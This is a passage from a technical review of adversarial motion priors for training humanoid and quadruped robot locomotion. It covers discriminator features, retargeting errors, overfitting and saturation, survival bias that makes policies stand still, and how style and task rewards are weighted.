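The hand-designed reward used the same features and reference data as ADP but scored low, which suggests that the discriminator itself contributes a lot. ADP's advantage over AMP is harder to interpret. Falls add a fixed penalty to the recovery time and the velocity error, so those two columns partly repeat the success rate. Lee and colleagues also state that AMP's success rate stayed above 80% for pushes of up to 99 newton-seconds, which conflicts with the 73.4% in their table for pushes of exactly that strength.

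Lee and colleagues also trained the AMP policy in this comparison without human motion, converting the computed trajectories into joint movements and using those as its reference data. Both methods therefore drew on the same source of data, but as they acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show how ADP would perform against AMP trained on good motion capture. The two discriminators' inputs also differed in more than physics. ADP's discriminator received the command and the deviation from it, while the features listed for AMP are all measurements of the body.

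Removing features one at a time showed that the most useful was also the simplest, a yes-or-no indicator of contact for each foot. Without it, ADP's success rate fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. The rate fell to 45.3% without angular momentum and to 82.0% without contact forces.

Window length mattered as much. The success rate was 28.1% with one step, 49.2% with four, 91.4% with eight and 33.6% with sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at sixteen partly to timing, since a robot that reacts to pushes drifts from the schedule of the computed trajectories. A discriminator with a long window can detect this difference even when the robot moves well. Because the results are so sensitive to window length, developers cannot safely copy it from one system to another.

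These experiments measured recovery from pushes, not natural appearance. ADP's discriminator receives no joint angles, so a robot could walk with its arms raised and lose little reward if its momentum and footfalls were right. Lee and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of features in future work. Human data for this may become available, since *Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting for Humanoid Locomotion via Multi-Contact Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization* (2026) estimates foot contacts and ground forces from recordings of people.

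### Objects in the scene

A character that squats beside a chair can have the same joint angles as one that sits on it. *Synthesizing Physical Character-Scene Interactions* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore also gives the discriminator the object's position and orientation relative to the character. The discriminator can then score a sitting pose as realistic only if there is a chair underneath.

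This requires recordings that include the objects. For sitting and lying down, Hassan and colleagues used 100 minutes of motion capture with seven pieces of furniture. For carrying, they recorded 15 clips of a person with one box and tracked the box with optical markers. They trained the character with about 350 pieces of furniture and with boxes from half to one and a half times the original size. In tests with new furniture, the character succeeded in 90.4% of trials at sitting and 90.2% at lying down, and it succeeded in 94.3% of trials at carrying.

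A trial counted as a success if the hips, head or box came within 20 or 30 cm of a target, depending on the task, so the success rates do not measure realism directly. Hassan and colleagues compared their system with three others, but these worked so differently that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the object features. The main argument for those features is that joint angles alone cannot reveal a mistake like the squat beside the chair.

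### How retargeting errors enter the reference data

Humans and robots differ in limb length, joint range and the way their joints are built, so developers have to convert a recording to the robot's body before they can use it. This is called retargeting. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, present a method called General Motion Retargeting (GMR), which works as follows:

1. The user pairs parts of the human body with parts of the robot.
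2. The program aligns the resting poses of the two bodies and scales the recorded positions to the robot's size.
3. For each frame, it searches for joint angles within the robot's limits that bring each part close to its target.
4. It shifts the whole clip up or down so that the lowest point touches the ground.

None of these steps calculates forces or balance, so the result may be impossible for the robot to perform.

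Araújo and colleagues retargeted 21 motions to the G1 with GMR and two other open-source methods, PHC and ProtoMotions, and added versions made by the robot's manufacturer. They trained a separate tracking policy on each clip. For 14 of the motions, every version worked almost perfectly. The failures on the other seven had visible causes. In PHC's versions of two long dances, the robot sank into the ground, by 60 cm in one case, and the policies completed none of 100 trials. The policies trained on GMR's versions completed all 100. ProtoMotions made the robot's legs pass through each other in a stop-and-go run, and the policy completed 20 of 100 trials. GMR produced sudden jumps in the waist angle in one dance, and the policy completed 96 trials in the simulator used for training but only 51 in a second simulator.

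A tracking policy fails visibly when its target is impossible. With AMP, the effect of an error in the reference motion depends on whether the robot can reproduce it. If retargeting turns the feet inward or lets them slide while they bear weight, the robot can do the same, and it earns style reward for doing so.

If the reference clips contain an error that the robot cannot reproduce, the discriminator can use it to tell the clips from the robot's movement. For example, if the waist jumps in every clip, the discriminator can give low scores to all of the robot's movement because it lacks those jumps. Natural movement then earns little more reward than unnatural movement.

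An error in only a few clips should do less harm. According to *Words into Action* (2023), an advantage of AMP is that the policy can ignore segments it cannot perform and imitate the others. This does not help when every clip has the same flaw.

The choice of features also affects which errors in the reference clips matter. AMP's features do not include pelvis height, so the discriminator cannot directly detect that the body in a clip has sunk into the floor. Such a clip can still disrupt training through reference state initialization, which would start some episodes with the robot's feet below the ground.

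Researchers disagree about how much small errors in the reference motions matter. *OmniTrack* (2026) reports that even minor ones can significantly hinder learning, and *OmniRetarget* (2025) reports that retargeting quality directly affects success rates. *PHUMA* (2025) compares six retargeting methods and finds that faithfulness to the original motion matters most. Versions that differed mainly in ground penetration and foot sliding led to similar performance. Much of this evidence comes from policies that track clips, so it may not carry over to AMP.

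Accounts of GMR also differ. Araújo and colleagues describe its sudden jumps as rare, but *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that GMR often distorted joints and made body parts intersect in a test on 30 dance sequences. Both works promote their own methods and used different motions, so developers do better to measure their own clips. *ReActor* (2026) offers simple measures for this, including the share of frames in which the robot penetrates the ground by more than 1 cm, and the average speed of the feet and their distance from the ground when they should be standing on it.

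Fu and colleagues repair the clips before AMP training. They retarget human recordings with GMR and train a tracking policy to follow the results in simulation, with penalties for high torque, abrupt movement and unwanted contacts. Recordings of the simulated robot then replace the retargeted clips as reference motions. The simulated robot has performed every transition in the new dataset, so the discriminator can no longer recognize reference motions by their impossible poses. However, the new clips also contain any odd movements the tracking policy produced, and AMP will reward those too unless someone notices them and removes the affected clips.

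## Discriminator overfitting, and policies that stand still or shuffle

Repairing the reference clips removes one easy way to tell them from the robot's movement, but a discriminator can often find others. At 30 poses per second, the jogging clip in the AMP paper contains only about 24 transitions. The discriminator's architecture is similar to that of the policy, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, with more than 500,000 weights between them. A network of this size can memorize 24 transitions and give low scores to everything else, including natural jogging by the same actor. This is called discriminator overfitting, and it means the score no longer tracks how closely a movement resembles the recordings in general.

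A discriminator can also overfit to the policy's latest movement and stop detecting older faults, which can then return. AMP's replay buffer guards against this. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared more than 50 design choices and found that the largest buffers worked best.

### When every attempt earns about zero

The policy learns by comparing rewards, so better attempts have to earn more than worse ones. Suppose one attempt at walking ends in an immediate fall and another includes a clumsy step. If the discriminator scores them at −0.6 and −0.4, the style rewards are 0.36 and 0.51, a clear difference for PPO to learn from. A more confident discriminator might score them at −0.99 and −0.98, for rewards of 0.01 and 0.02. If both scores are −1 or lower, both rewards are exactly zero, which is called saturation.

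*A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021) describes discriminators so strict that the reward stays very low whatever progress the character makes. It also describes discriminators so weak that they miss errors, and the policy stops improving because its reward is already high. Li and colleagues consider saturation especially harmful in tasks such as walking on rough terrain, where the policy rarely makes a useful attempt by chance.

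Saturation can occur without overfitting, since even a sound discriminator can reject everything an untrained humanoid does. To tell the two problems apart, developers can keep some reference motion out of training and have the discriminator score it. If the discriminator scores the held-out motion high and the policy's motion low, it has learned something general. If it scores both low, it has probably memorized its training clips.

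A feature that closes a loophole can also push the discriminator toward saturation by making the policy's motion too easy to distinguish from the recordings. Xu and Karamouzas found that adding velocities made training harder. Their character could not easily match the velocities computed from the recordings, so the discriminators recognized its movement even when its poses looked right. Peng and colleagues found that velocities helped with some motions, such as the roll that turned into a fixed pose without them. One likely reason for the difference is that Xu and Karamouzas gave their discriminators five consecutive frames, which already show how the body moves, while AMP uses two.

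The table lists signs to look for with AMP's least-squares reward. They follow from how the reward works, and a real training run may show several at once.

| Problem | In the training log | In the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the clips | Training clips score near 1, but held-out clips score near −1 | Little further improvement, even if the movement already looks fairly natural |
| Overfitting to recent movement | Style reward and pose error swing up and down | Old faults return |
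| Saturation | Nearly all of the policy's movement scores near −1 | Flailing, falling or standing still |
| Weak discriminator | Style reward stays near or above 0.75 | Visible errors remain |
| Survival without imitation | Episodes reach their maximum length, but reward per step stays flat | Standing or shuffling |

A plot of total style reward per episode can hide the problem in the last row, because the total rises whenever the character stays upright longer. Reward per step and episode length need separate plots.

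### Holding the discriminator back

Most remedies for overfitting and saturation limit how sharply the discriminator can separate the two kinds of movement. Peng and colleagues tested the gradient penalty by removing it and retraining the characters on single clips. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, and the final policies had visible flaws. With the penalty, training was steadier and the characters learned many skills much faster.

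Xu and Karamouzas saw a more extreme effect when they trained a character on a spinning jump and a long jump. Without a gradient penalty, the discriminators easily recognized the character's movement, the reward stayed very low, and the policy learned almost nothing in 20 million steps.

Their penalty differs from AMP's, which flattens the score at reference transitions. Xu and Karamouzas take random points between a reference sample and a policy sample and push the slope there toward 1:

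$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D\rVert-1)^2\big]$$

This discourages both cliffs and flat stretches in the region the policy has to cross to reach the recordings.

They also averaged the scores of 32 discriminators that shared every layer except the last. Sharing layers kept the ensemble to about 382,000 parameters, compared with 1.15 million for the policy. An ensemble of 32 differing discriminators is harder to overtrain than a single one. With one or eight, the policy did not learn the jumps effectively, while 64 discriminators missed small errors in the movement. To further limit overtraining, samples that a discriminator already classified correctly by a set margin did not contribute to the loss.

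Orsini and colleagues tested such choices on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, randomly varying dozens of settings, and compared the gradient penalty with six other ways to restrain a discriminator. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, about as well as two standard machine learning techniques: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

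The four easiest locomotion tasks needed no such restraint, but the humanoid and the harder hand tasks benefited from it. A low learning rate also helped, and a discriminator with no restraint inside the network did best when it learned 100 to 300 times more slowly than the policy. This suggests that the gradient penalty is one of several effective choices, and that developers should tune it together with the learning rate.

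The comparison has some limits as a guide to building motion priors. Orsini and colleagues scored policies by task reward, so a policy with an odd gait could still do well. The humanoid demonstrations came from another trained policy, and only two tasks had human demonstrations, in which a simulated hand opened a door or hammered a nail. On those two tasks, restraining the discriminator helped more, and smaller networks and lower learning rates worked better. They infer that quirks in human demonstrations are easier to overfit. AMP may have the same problem, because motion capture is also human data.

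These experiments date from 2021, but gradient penalties remain common in humanoid work. *DAMP* (2026), on humanoid locomotion, uses one to stabilize AMP. *Push the Limit* (2026), on sprinting and sharp turns with a full-scale humanoid, applies penalties at both reference and policy samples so that the discriminator's score stays smooth well away from the recordings.

### The front flip that became a shuffle

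A policy trained with AMP can converge to the wrong movement even with a gradient penalty and a replay buffer. One character trained with both shuffled forward instead of imitating a 1.65-second front flip.

AMP's average pose error on the front flip was 0.425 m, compared with 0.278 m for tracking. AMP's error varied by only about 0.01 m across three training runs, so the failure was probably not due to one unlucky run. The front flip was also hard for tracking, which had an error of only 0.076 m on the backflip. AMP did not fail on flips in general, since its error was 0.150 m on the backflip and 0.124 m on the sideflip, where tracking had 0.191 m.

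A character learning a front flip has to leave the ground, rotate and land on its feet. Early attempts will usually end in a bad landing, and in most of these experiments the episode ended as soon as any body part other than the feet touched the ground. Reference state initialization should have helped, because some episodes began mid-flip, but the character still had to learn the takeoff and landing.

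Tracking can also discourage shuffling effectively by ending an episode when the character strays too far from the clip's pose at that moment. A character that shuffles while the clip shows a flip soon stops earning reward. Peng and colleagues point out that AMP cannot directly use this rule, because it does not tie the character to a particular frame. AMP can combine many clips for the same reason.

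### Why staying upright can earn more

Early termination gives the policy a reason to avoid risk, and since AMP's style reward is never negative, an extra step never lowers the total. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a non-negative reward acts as a hidden bonus for survival, whatever the discriminator has learned.

Consider a made-up example with a discount factor of 0.99. One policy shuffles for 500 steps and earns 0.3 per step. Another imitates the clip much better and earns 0.9 per step, but falls after 30 steps. Their discounted returns are

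$$0.3\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{500}}{1-0.99}\approx 29.8$$

$$0.9\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{30}}{1-0.99}\approx 23.4$$

Reinforcement learning therefore favors the shuffle, even though the other movement earns three times as much reward per step. The other movement would have to last 41 steps to earn more in total. The policy might learn to sustain it that long with practice, but until then training pushes the policy toward the shuffle.

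Which behavior earns the higher return depends on the ratio between the two rewards, not on their size. If saturation cuts the rewards to 0.01 for the shuffle and 0.03 for a clumsy attempt at the real motion, the returns are 0.99 and 0.78, so the shuffle still earns more. Retraining the discriminator should lower the reward for a shuffle that does not appear in the clips, but this helps only if the reward for clumsy attempts falls proportionally less.

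Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the hidden bonus with Hopper, a standard simulated hopping robot. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that gave every movement a 0.5 probability of being real. Under GAIL's reward, the policy then received a constant 0.69 per step, which contained no information about the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioral cloning. Hopper's own scoring also rewards survival, which helps explain the result, but the experiment shows that a rising score may not come from imitation.

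Orsini and colleagues found the same effect across five tasks in which longer episodes usually meant better behavior. GAIL's never-negative reward did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when they corrected for how episodes end. They concluded that the bias, rather than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

This bias can be useful at first, because a humanoid has to stay upright before it can walk. The bias becomes a problem when the policy learns to balance and then stops improving.

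### The robot that stood still for ten seconds

In a September 2026 study, Zou and colleagues showed this outcome on a simulated Unitree G1. They used a single clip of steady forward walking from LAFAN1, about seven seconds long, and gave no task reward for speed. For AMP, they used the MimicKit version. Each policy trained for 50 million transitions, in episodes of at most 500 steps, or ten seconds.

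Zou and colleagues trained each method under two starting conditions. In one, episodes began from states in the walking clip. In the other, the robot always began at rest in its default pose, far from anything in the clip. They tested each policy under the condition it had trained under.

| Starting state | Reward | Falls in 1,024 episodes | Forward speed | Leg motion compared with the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
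| From the clip | AMP | 3 | 0.478 m/s | 104% |
| From the clip | Flow-matched | 0 | 0.727 m/s | 112% |
| Fixed pose | AMP | 0 | 0.000 m/s | 3% |
| Fixed pose | Flow-matched | 129 | 0.338 m/s | 75% |

When training began from the fixed pose, the AMP policy survived all 500 steps in every episode but stayed in place. A test that counted only falls would give it a perfect score and rank it above the flow-matched policy, which walked. AMP also produced a policy that walked when training began from states in the clip. Zou and colleagues measured speed in the second half of each episode, so momentum from a mid-stride start cannot explain the difference.

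The walking clip probably makes a fixed start especially difficult because it shows steady walking and no first step from rest. The robot has to go through movements that the clip does not contain before it reaches the ones that are rewarded.

### How the flow-matched reward works

Zou and colleagues designed their reward to stay informative when the policy's movement is far from the recordings. They replaced the discriminator with a network that learns which direction leads toward the reference motion.

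1. The program turns every ten frames of movement into a point in a space of 2,390 dimensions. The policy's movement and the walking clip each form a cloud of points.
2. It works out how to move the policy's cloud onto the clip's cloud while keeping the total squared distance small, a calculation known as optimal transport. Each policy point gets several possible destinations, each with a probability.
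3. A network learns a score that should rise along these routes. For a policy point $x$ and a destination $z$, the program also trains the network at points in between, $x_\tau=(1-\tau)x+\tau z$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. The slope there should match $z-x$, the direction and distance of the whole route. This technique is called flow matching.
4. The program compares each score $S$ with the rest of the latest batch and converts it into a reward:

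$$r=2\sigma\left(\frac{S-m}{q}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the median score, $q$ is the spread of the middle half of the scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

The full method also trains the network on the score's value and slope at the policy's own points, and corrects the score for how close a movement is to what the policy already does.

The last step protects against saturation. The median movement always gets a reward of 1, and a movement whose score is $q$ above the median gets 1.46, even if nothing in the batch looks like walking. As long as the scores rank movements sensibly, the reward still favors the better of the policy's poor attempts.

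However, this reward is also never negative, and the policy receives around 1 per step for staying up. The policy still learned to walk from the fixed pose, so a survival bonus does not always lead to standing still. The outcome depends on whether the reward for moving closer to the recordings is clear enough to overcome the bonus.

When Zou and colleagues removed the training on the points in between, the speed from the fixed pose fell from 0.338 to 0.147 m/s, and the number of falls rose from 129 to 243. When they also removed the training on slopes at the policy's own points, the speed fell to 0.047 m/s.

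Policies can stand still even without a discriminator. Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler transport reward, which compared each new frame with an average of the matching frames in the clip. Policies trained with this reward stood almost still under both starting conditions. The average mixed frames from different parts of the stride, so forward and backward leg movements canceled out and the target lost about 90% of its leg speed.

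The study used only one training seed and one clip, and it did not include a physical robot. Zou and colleagues do not claim that saturation alone explains why AMP stood still, and the methods differed in other ways, including feature normalization. The AMP version used cross-entropy, so the study does not test the least-squares loss from 2021.

The training budget may also matter. From the fixed pose, the flow-matched policy moved at 0.005 m/s after 30 million transitions and 0.177 m/s after 40 million, so at 30 million it would have looked almost as stuck as AMP. Peng and colleagues trained their original characters for at least twice as long, so the AMP policy might have started walking with more training.

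### Starting poses and termination rules

Reference state initialization has the most direct support of the remedies here, since the AMP policy on the G1 walked with it and stood still without it. When a robot starts mid-stride, taking the next step may be the easiest way to avoid a fall.

It does not guarantee success, as the front flip shows. A physical robot also usually starts from a standing pose, not in mid-stride, and the G1 study did not test whether the policy trained from the walking clip could start from rest. Developers should therefore test the robot's actual starting pose and may need to add clips of people standing and starting to walk.

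Xu and Karamouzas also drew starting poses from between the recorded frames, so the discriminators could not simply memorize the frames. They added noise to the starting poses and the corresponding reference samples, mainly so that the character could switch between motions whose poses did not match exactly.

Early termination is harder to get right. It keeps a character from collecting reward on the ground, but it also penalizes failed attempts at a difficult movement. A developer could also end an episode when the robot has made no progress for a few seconds. This would remove the benefit of standing still in a walking task, but it would wrongly penalize pauses that appear in the clips.

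### Shifting the reward

Another remedy is to subtract a constant from the reward so that poor imitation earns a negative reward. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.5 per step changes the shuffle's return from 29.8 to −19.9 and the better movement's from 23.4 to 10.4, so the better movement now has the higher return.

The same change can encourage falling. Suppose an untrained policy earns 0.1 per step before the subtraction and −0.4 afterward. Staying up for 500 steps gives a discounted return of −39.7, while falling after ten steps gives −3.8. A policy that cannot yet imitate the clip therefore gets a higher return by ending the episode quickly.

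*Push the Limit* reports exactly this problem: negative style rewards taught the policy to end episodes early. The remedy was a reward that cannot fall below zero:

$$r^S=e^{\tanh(\alpha D)}-e^{-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The reward ranges from 0 to about 2.35, and a movement with a score of 0 still receives 0.63. This removes the incentive to fall but restores the bonus for staying upright.

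Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue for a reward that can be either positive or negative:

$$r=\log D-\log(1-D)$$

In this formula, $D$ is the probability that the movement came from the expert. Jena and colleagues consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is never negative, an agent can collect more of it by hovering near the goal, alternating right and wrong moves, than by finishing. They calculate that hovering gives the higher return whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618, which includes nearly all practical settings. If the penalty for a wrong move equals the reward for a right one, finishing always gives the higher return.

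They assume a perfect discriminator and an agent that can already follow the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the same reward is mostly negative early in training, because the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained policy, so agents often learn to end episodes quickly. An untrained humanoid faces this problem because it cannot yet produce the movement that would earn positive rewards. The problem is not inevitable, since Xu and Karamouzas used an ensemble reward that ranged from −1 to 1 and their characters still learned to walk, jump and kick.

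Kostrikov and colleagues propose having the discriminator score the end of an episode too. They add an artificial final state to the data, so the policy can be rewarded for ending an episode the way the demonstrations do. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, policies learned from human demonstrations with this change, but failed completely without it.

Jena and colleagues object that such a discriminator may not distinguish good endings from bad ones, such as opening the right or the wrong door. It is also limited for walking, because a clip of steady walking has no natural ending. The discriminator would learn that every fall came from the policy, and falls would earn close to zero under GAIL's reward. AMP already gives a fall zero reward, so standing still would keep its advantage.

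### Wasserstein losses

Developers can also replace the discriminator's loss with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection of movements would have to shift to match another. Suppose stride length were the only feature and every stride in the clip measured 60 cm. A perfect classifier would reject strides of 0 and 20 cm with equal confidence, but the Wasserstein distance would fall from 60 to 40 cm as the policy's strides lengthened from 0 to 20 cm.

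To estimate this distance, the discriminator, now usually called a critic, learns to make its average score as high as possible on the recordings and as low as possible on the policy's movement:

$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[D]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[D]$$

The slope of the score must not exceed 1, because otherwise the critic could make the gap between the averages arbitrarily large. A gradient penalty usually enforces this limit approximately.

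*HumanMimic* (2023) used this approach for humanoid walking to avoid the vanishing gradients of GAIL's cross-entropy loss. Scores under the new loss had no upper or lower bound, so *HumanMimic* added a soft limit. *Push the Limit* and *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) both bound the score with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

This bound can bring back some of the original problem. The tanh of −3 is −0.995 and that of −4 is −0.999, so two poor movements with clearly different raw scores can get almost the same reward. Scaling the scores down before applying tanh preserves more of that difference but reduces the difference between good and excellent movement.

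The soccer work compared the Wasserstein loss with AMP's least-squares loss. The least-squares policy learned the general style of the recordings, but its movement was noticeably less natural. This supports using the Wasserstein loss for that robot and dataset, but it does not show that the loss would have produced the front flip or made the G1 walk from a fixed pose. Zou and colleagues did not include a Wasserstein critic in their comparison.

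A reward based on distance can also favor standing still over learning to walk. A robot standing upright may be closer to the recorded walking poses than one that stumbles while learning its first step, so a policy could lose reward when it starts learning to walk. A task reward for forward speed would counter this if it were large enough to outweigh the style reward for standing still.

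## Weighing style against the task

The task reward discourages standing still and the style reward discourages bizarre gaits, each to a degree that depends on the weights developers give them. Because AMP adds the weighted rewards together, a policy can make up for lost style reward with task reward, so the style reward does not rule out unnatural movement.

### What an odd gait costs

In an invented example, a humanoid can follow its commands with an odd gait or a natural one. The odd gait earns 0.95 per step for the task and 0.2 for style. The natural gait earns 0.8 for the task and 0.75 for style, which is the style reward a perfect imitator receives. Which gait earns more in total depends on how the two rewards are weighted.

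| Task weight | Style weight | Odd gait | Natural gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.463 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.795 |

At equal weights the natural gait wins easily. The odd gait earns 0.15 more for the task and 0.55 less for style, so if $w^G$ is the task weight and the two weights add up to 1, the gaits tie when

$$0.15\,w^G=0.55\,(1-w^G)$$

This gives a task weight of about 0.79. At higher weights, reinforcement learning favors the odd gait, even though the discriminator correctly gives it a low score.

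A better discriminator helps only a little. The style reward cannot fall below zero, so an odd gait can lose at most about 0.75 per step, times the style weight. If the discriminator gave the odd gait no style reward, the tie would move from 0.79 to 0.83. At equal weights, a movement that earned over 0.75 more task reward per step than any natural one would still earn more total reward, however bizarre it looked. That can happen when natural movement barely accomplishes the task.

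Published weights are a poor guide to how style trades off against the task, because multiplying the task reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. Developers also differ in what they count as the task. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, at which the odd gait in the example would earn the higher total reward. But the task part of that reward already includes penalties for poor posture, jerky actions, effort and unwanted contacts, so an odd gait would probably lose task reward as well. It is more informative to log the two weighted rewards separately and compare how much each changes between good and bad movement.

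### AMP compared with training without motion data

Peng and colleagues weighted the style and task rewards equally in all their tasks. They also trained characters from scratch on the task reward alone, without any motion data. They report that characters trained with AMP performed the tasks about as well as those trained without it and moved in a much more lifelike way.

The evidence is stronger for task performance than for lifelike movement. Learning curves show the task performance, but the only evidence for lifelike movement is a video of the characters, with no numerical measure of naturalness. The difference in movement may well be obvious to anyone who watches the video, but a viewer's impression is hard to compare with results from other systems.

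Similar task performance also suggests that these tasks had natural solutions nearly as good as the best unnatural ones. People are good at walking to a place or kicking a ball, so copying them lowers performance little. A less suitable style lowers it more. When the character had to dribble a soccer ball to a target, it achieved a task return of 0.78 with ordinary walking, jogging and running clips, but 0.60 with the zombie's shamble. For reaching a location, the returns were 0.63 and 0.50. The weights were the same each time, so a developer choosing them has to consider how well the clips suit the task.

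### A robot dog trained with three different rewards

Escontrela and colleagues measured both the benefit and the drawback in their quadruped study. They compared three policies. The first had no style reward and vibrated its legs, the second had the hand-designed reward with 13 style terms, and the third used AMP.

For AMP, Escontrela and colleagues retargeted 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd to the A1, a four-legged robot. The clips showed the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They gave the style reward a weight of 0.65 and the task reward a weight of 0.35. The task reward was for following commands to move forward, move sideways or turn. Training took 16 hours on one GPU, which simulated 5,280 robots at once for a total of 4 billion steps.

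The table gives the average speed and the mechanical cost of transport for each policy in simulation.

| Commanded speed | AMP | Hand-designed style | No style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 m/s, cost 1.07 | 0.41 m/s, cost 1.54 | 0.42 m/s, cost 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 m/s, cost 0.93 | 0.88 m/s, cost 1.37 | 0.82 m/s, cost 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 m/s, cost 1.02 | 1.28 m/s, cost 1.40 | 1.22 m/s, cost 6.05 |
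| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 m/s, cost 1.12 | 1.67 m/s, cost 1.41 | 1.61 m/s, cost 5.18 |

AMP's cost of transport was 21% to 32% lower than that of the hand-designed reward. (The paper's text gives 1.65 as the upper end of the hand-designed range, but the highest figure in its table is 1.54.) Both missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 m/s, with AMP slightly too slow at every speed and the hand-designed reward slightly too fast. The policy without a style reward missed by only about 0.02 m/s. Moving in a way that a real robot could survive therefore required some loss of accuracy.

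Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy savings to the dog's gait, since evolution has made animal gaits efficient. The robot also changed gait with speed, as animals do, switching from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. A canter uses a burst of energy at each push-off and little while the body is in the air.

At least part of the savings has a simpler explanation. The hand-designed reward penalized torque and joint acceleration with very small weights and had no energy term, so AMP was not compared with a reward designed to save energy. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) also found a lower cost of transport in quadruped policies that used animal motion. It suggests that the motion prior probably prevented the jumping gaits that the baseline's reward allowed, and it calls for a comparison with explicit energy penalties.

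The AMP policy also worked on a physical A1. During training, Escontrela and colleagues randomly varied the friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its motors, and disturbed its velocity, so that the policy could tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot. The robot followed changing speed and turning commands and walked a route with sharp turns, even though the dog clips did not include those exact speeds. The energy figures in the table come only from simulation.

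### What carries over to humanoids

The trade-off between the style and task weights works the same way for any body, and a humanoid policy can also exploit errors in a simulator. The energy savings are less certain to carry over to humanoids. A humanoid balances on two feet, and its motors and metal links differ from human muscles and tendons in ways that may change which gait uses the least energy.

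The closest humanoid test comes from *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, which trained policies for a Unitree G1 with and without AMP. The reference data were 127 walking clips from AMASS, a large motion capture collection. Each version had three training runs and 2,000 test episodes per evaluation. The table shows the results for forward commands.

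| | Without AMP | With AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport at matched speeds | 0.564 | 0.498 |
| Error in following the command | 0.110 m/s | 0.256 m/s |
| Episodes in which the robot got stuck | 0.02% | 15.95% |

Matching the speeds matters because energy use per meter depends on speed, and the policies without AMP walked at about 1.23 m/s, while those with AMP walked at 0.86 to 1.00 m/s. After this correction, AMP still reduced the cost of transport by 11.7% on average, though the reduction varied considerably between runs. On the physical robot, AMP lowered the cost of transport for walking forward from 0.581 to 0.521, but that test compared only one policy with AMP and one without, over a few walks in each direction. Escontrela and colleagues counted only the energy the A1's motors put into a movement, while the G1 figures also include the energy the motors absorb, so the two robots'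 figures are not comparable.

The loss in task performance was larger than for the A1, despite a style weight of only 0.1. The paper attributes this loss to slow acceleration. With AMP, the robot took longer to reach the commanded speed than it did without AMP, when it accelerated quickly and overshot. But making no progress in one of six episodes is a more serious problem than a slow start, and how often this happened varied widely between training runs.

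Another remedy is to make early training easier. The researchers trained another version with gravity tilted by up to five degrees at first, as if the robot were walking gently downhill, and with temporary rewards for making progress with little motor work. They removed both aids later in training but kept AMP at the same weight. The share of stuck episodes fell to 4.6%, and the energy savings over the original policy without AMP rose to 18.7%. Part of the apparent conflict between style and task therefore came from difficulty in learning.

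### When style outweighs the task

Too much weight on style causes the opposite failure. Suppose a humanoid has to reach a target behind it. If it keeps strolling in the wrong direction, it earns 0.1 for the task and 0.75 for style. If it makes a sharp, slightly awkward turn toward the target, it earns 0.9 for the task and 0.4 for style. Strolling earns the higher weighted reward at any task weight below about 0.30. Together with the earlier example, this leaves a range of task weights from 0.30 to 0.79 in which the policy neither ignores the target nor adopts the odd gait. For a real task, nobody knows the limits of this range in advance, and it may not exist.

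A milder form of the problem limits agility without making the robot ignore its task. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *StyleLoco*, argue that adversarial imitation of motion capture gives natural movement but restricts how agile a robot can be, while hand-written rewards do the reverse. They tried to combine the two on the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, in two stages:

1. They trained a teacher policy with hand-written rewards to follow commands of up to 3.5 m/s. The teacher received information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact friction.
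2. They trained a student policy that uses only the robot's own sensors. One discriminator compared its movement with the teacher's, and another compared it with four clips from LAFAN1.

The student's reward was the sum of the task reward and the two discriminator rewards, each with its own weight:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{teacher}}\,r_{\text{teacher}}+w_{\text{dataset}}\,r_{\text{dataset}}$$

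Ma and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, using forward commands of up to 4.5 m/s.

| Training method | Reward for following speed | Survival, in steps | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator, human clips only | 4.229 | 813 | 0.065 |
| One discriminator, clips and teacher data mixed | 4.665 | 824 | 0.093 |
| Copying the teacher's actions, plus a discriminator for style | 5.059 | 827 | 0.079 |
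| Two discriminators | 5.485 | 847 | 0.081 |

Adding the teacher's discriminator raised the reward for following speed by 30% and energy use by 25%. Separate discriminators also worked better than one that received a mixture of both sources, probably because a single discriminator rewards movement that resembles either source, while two give the most reward to movement that resembles both.

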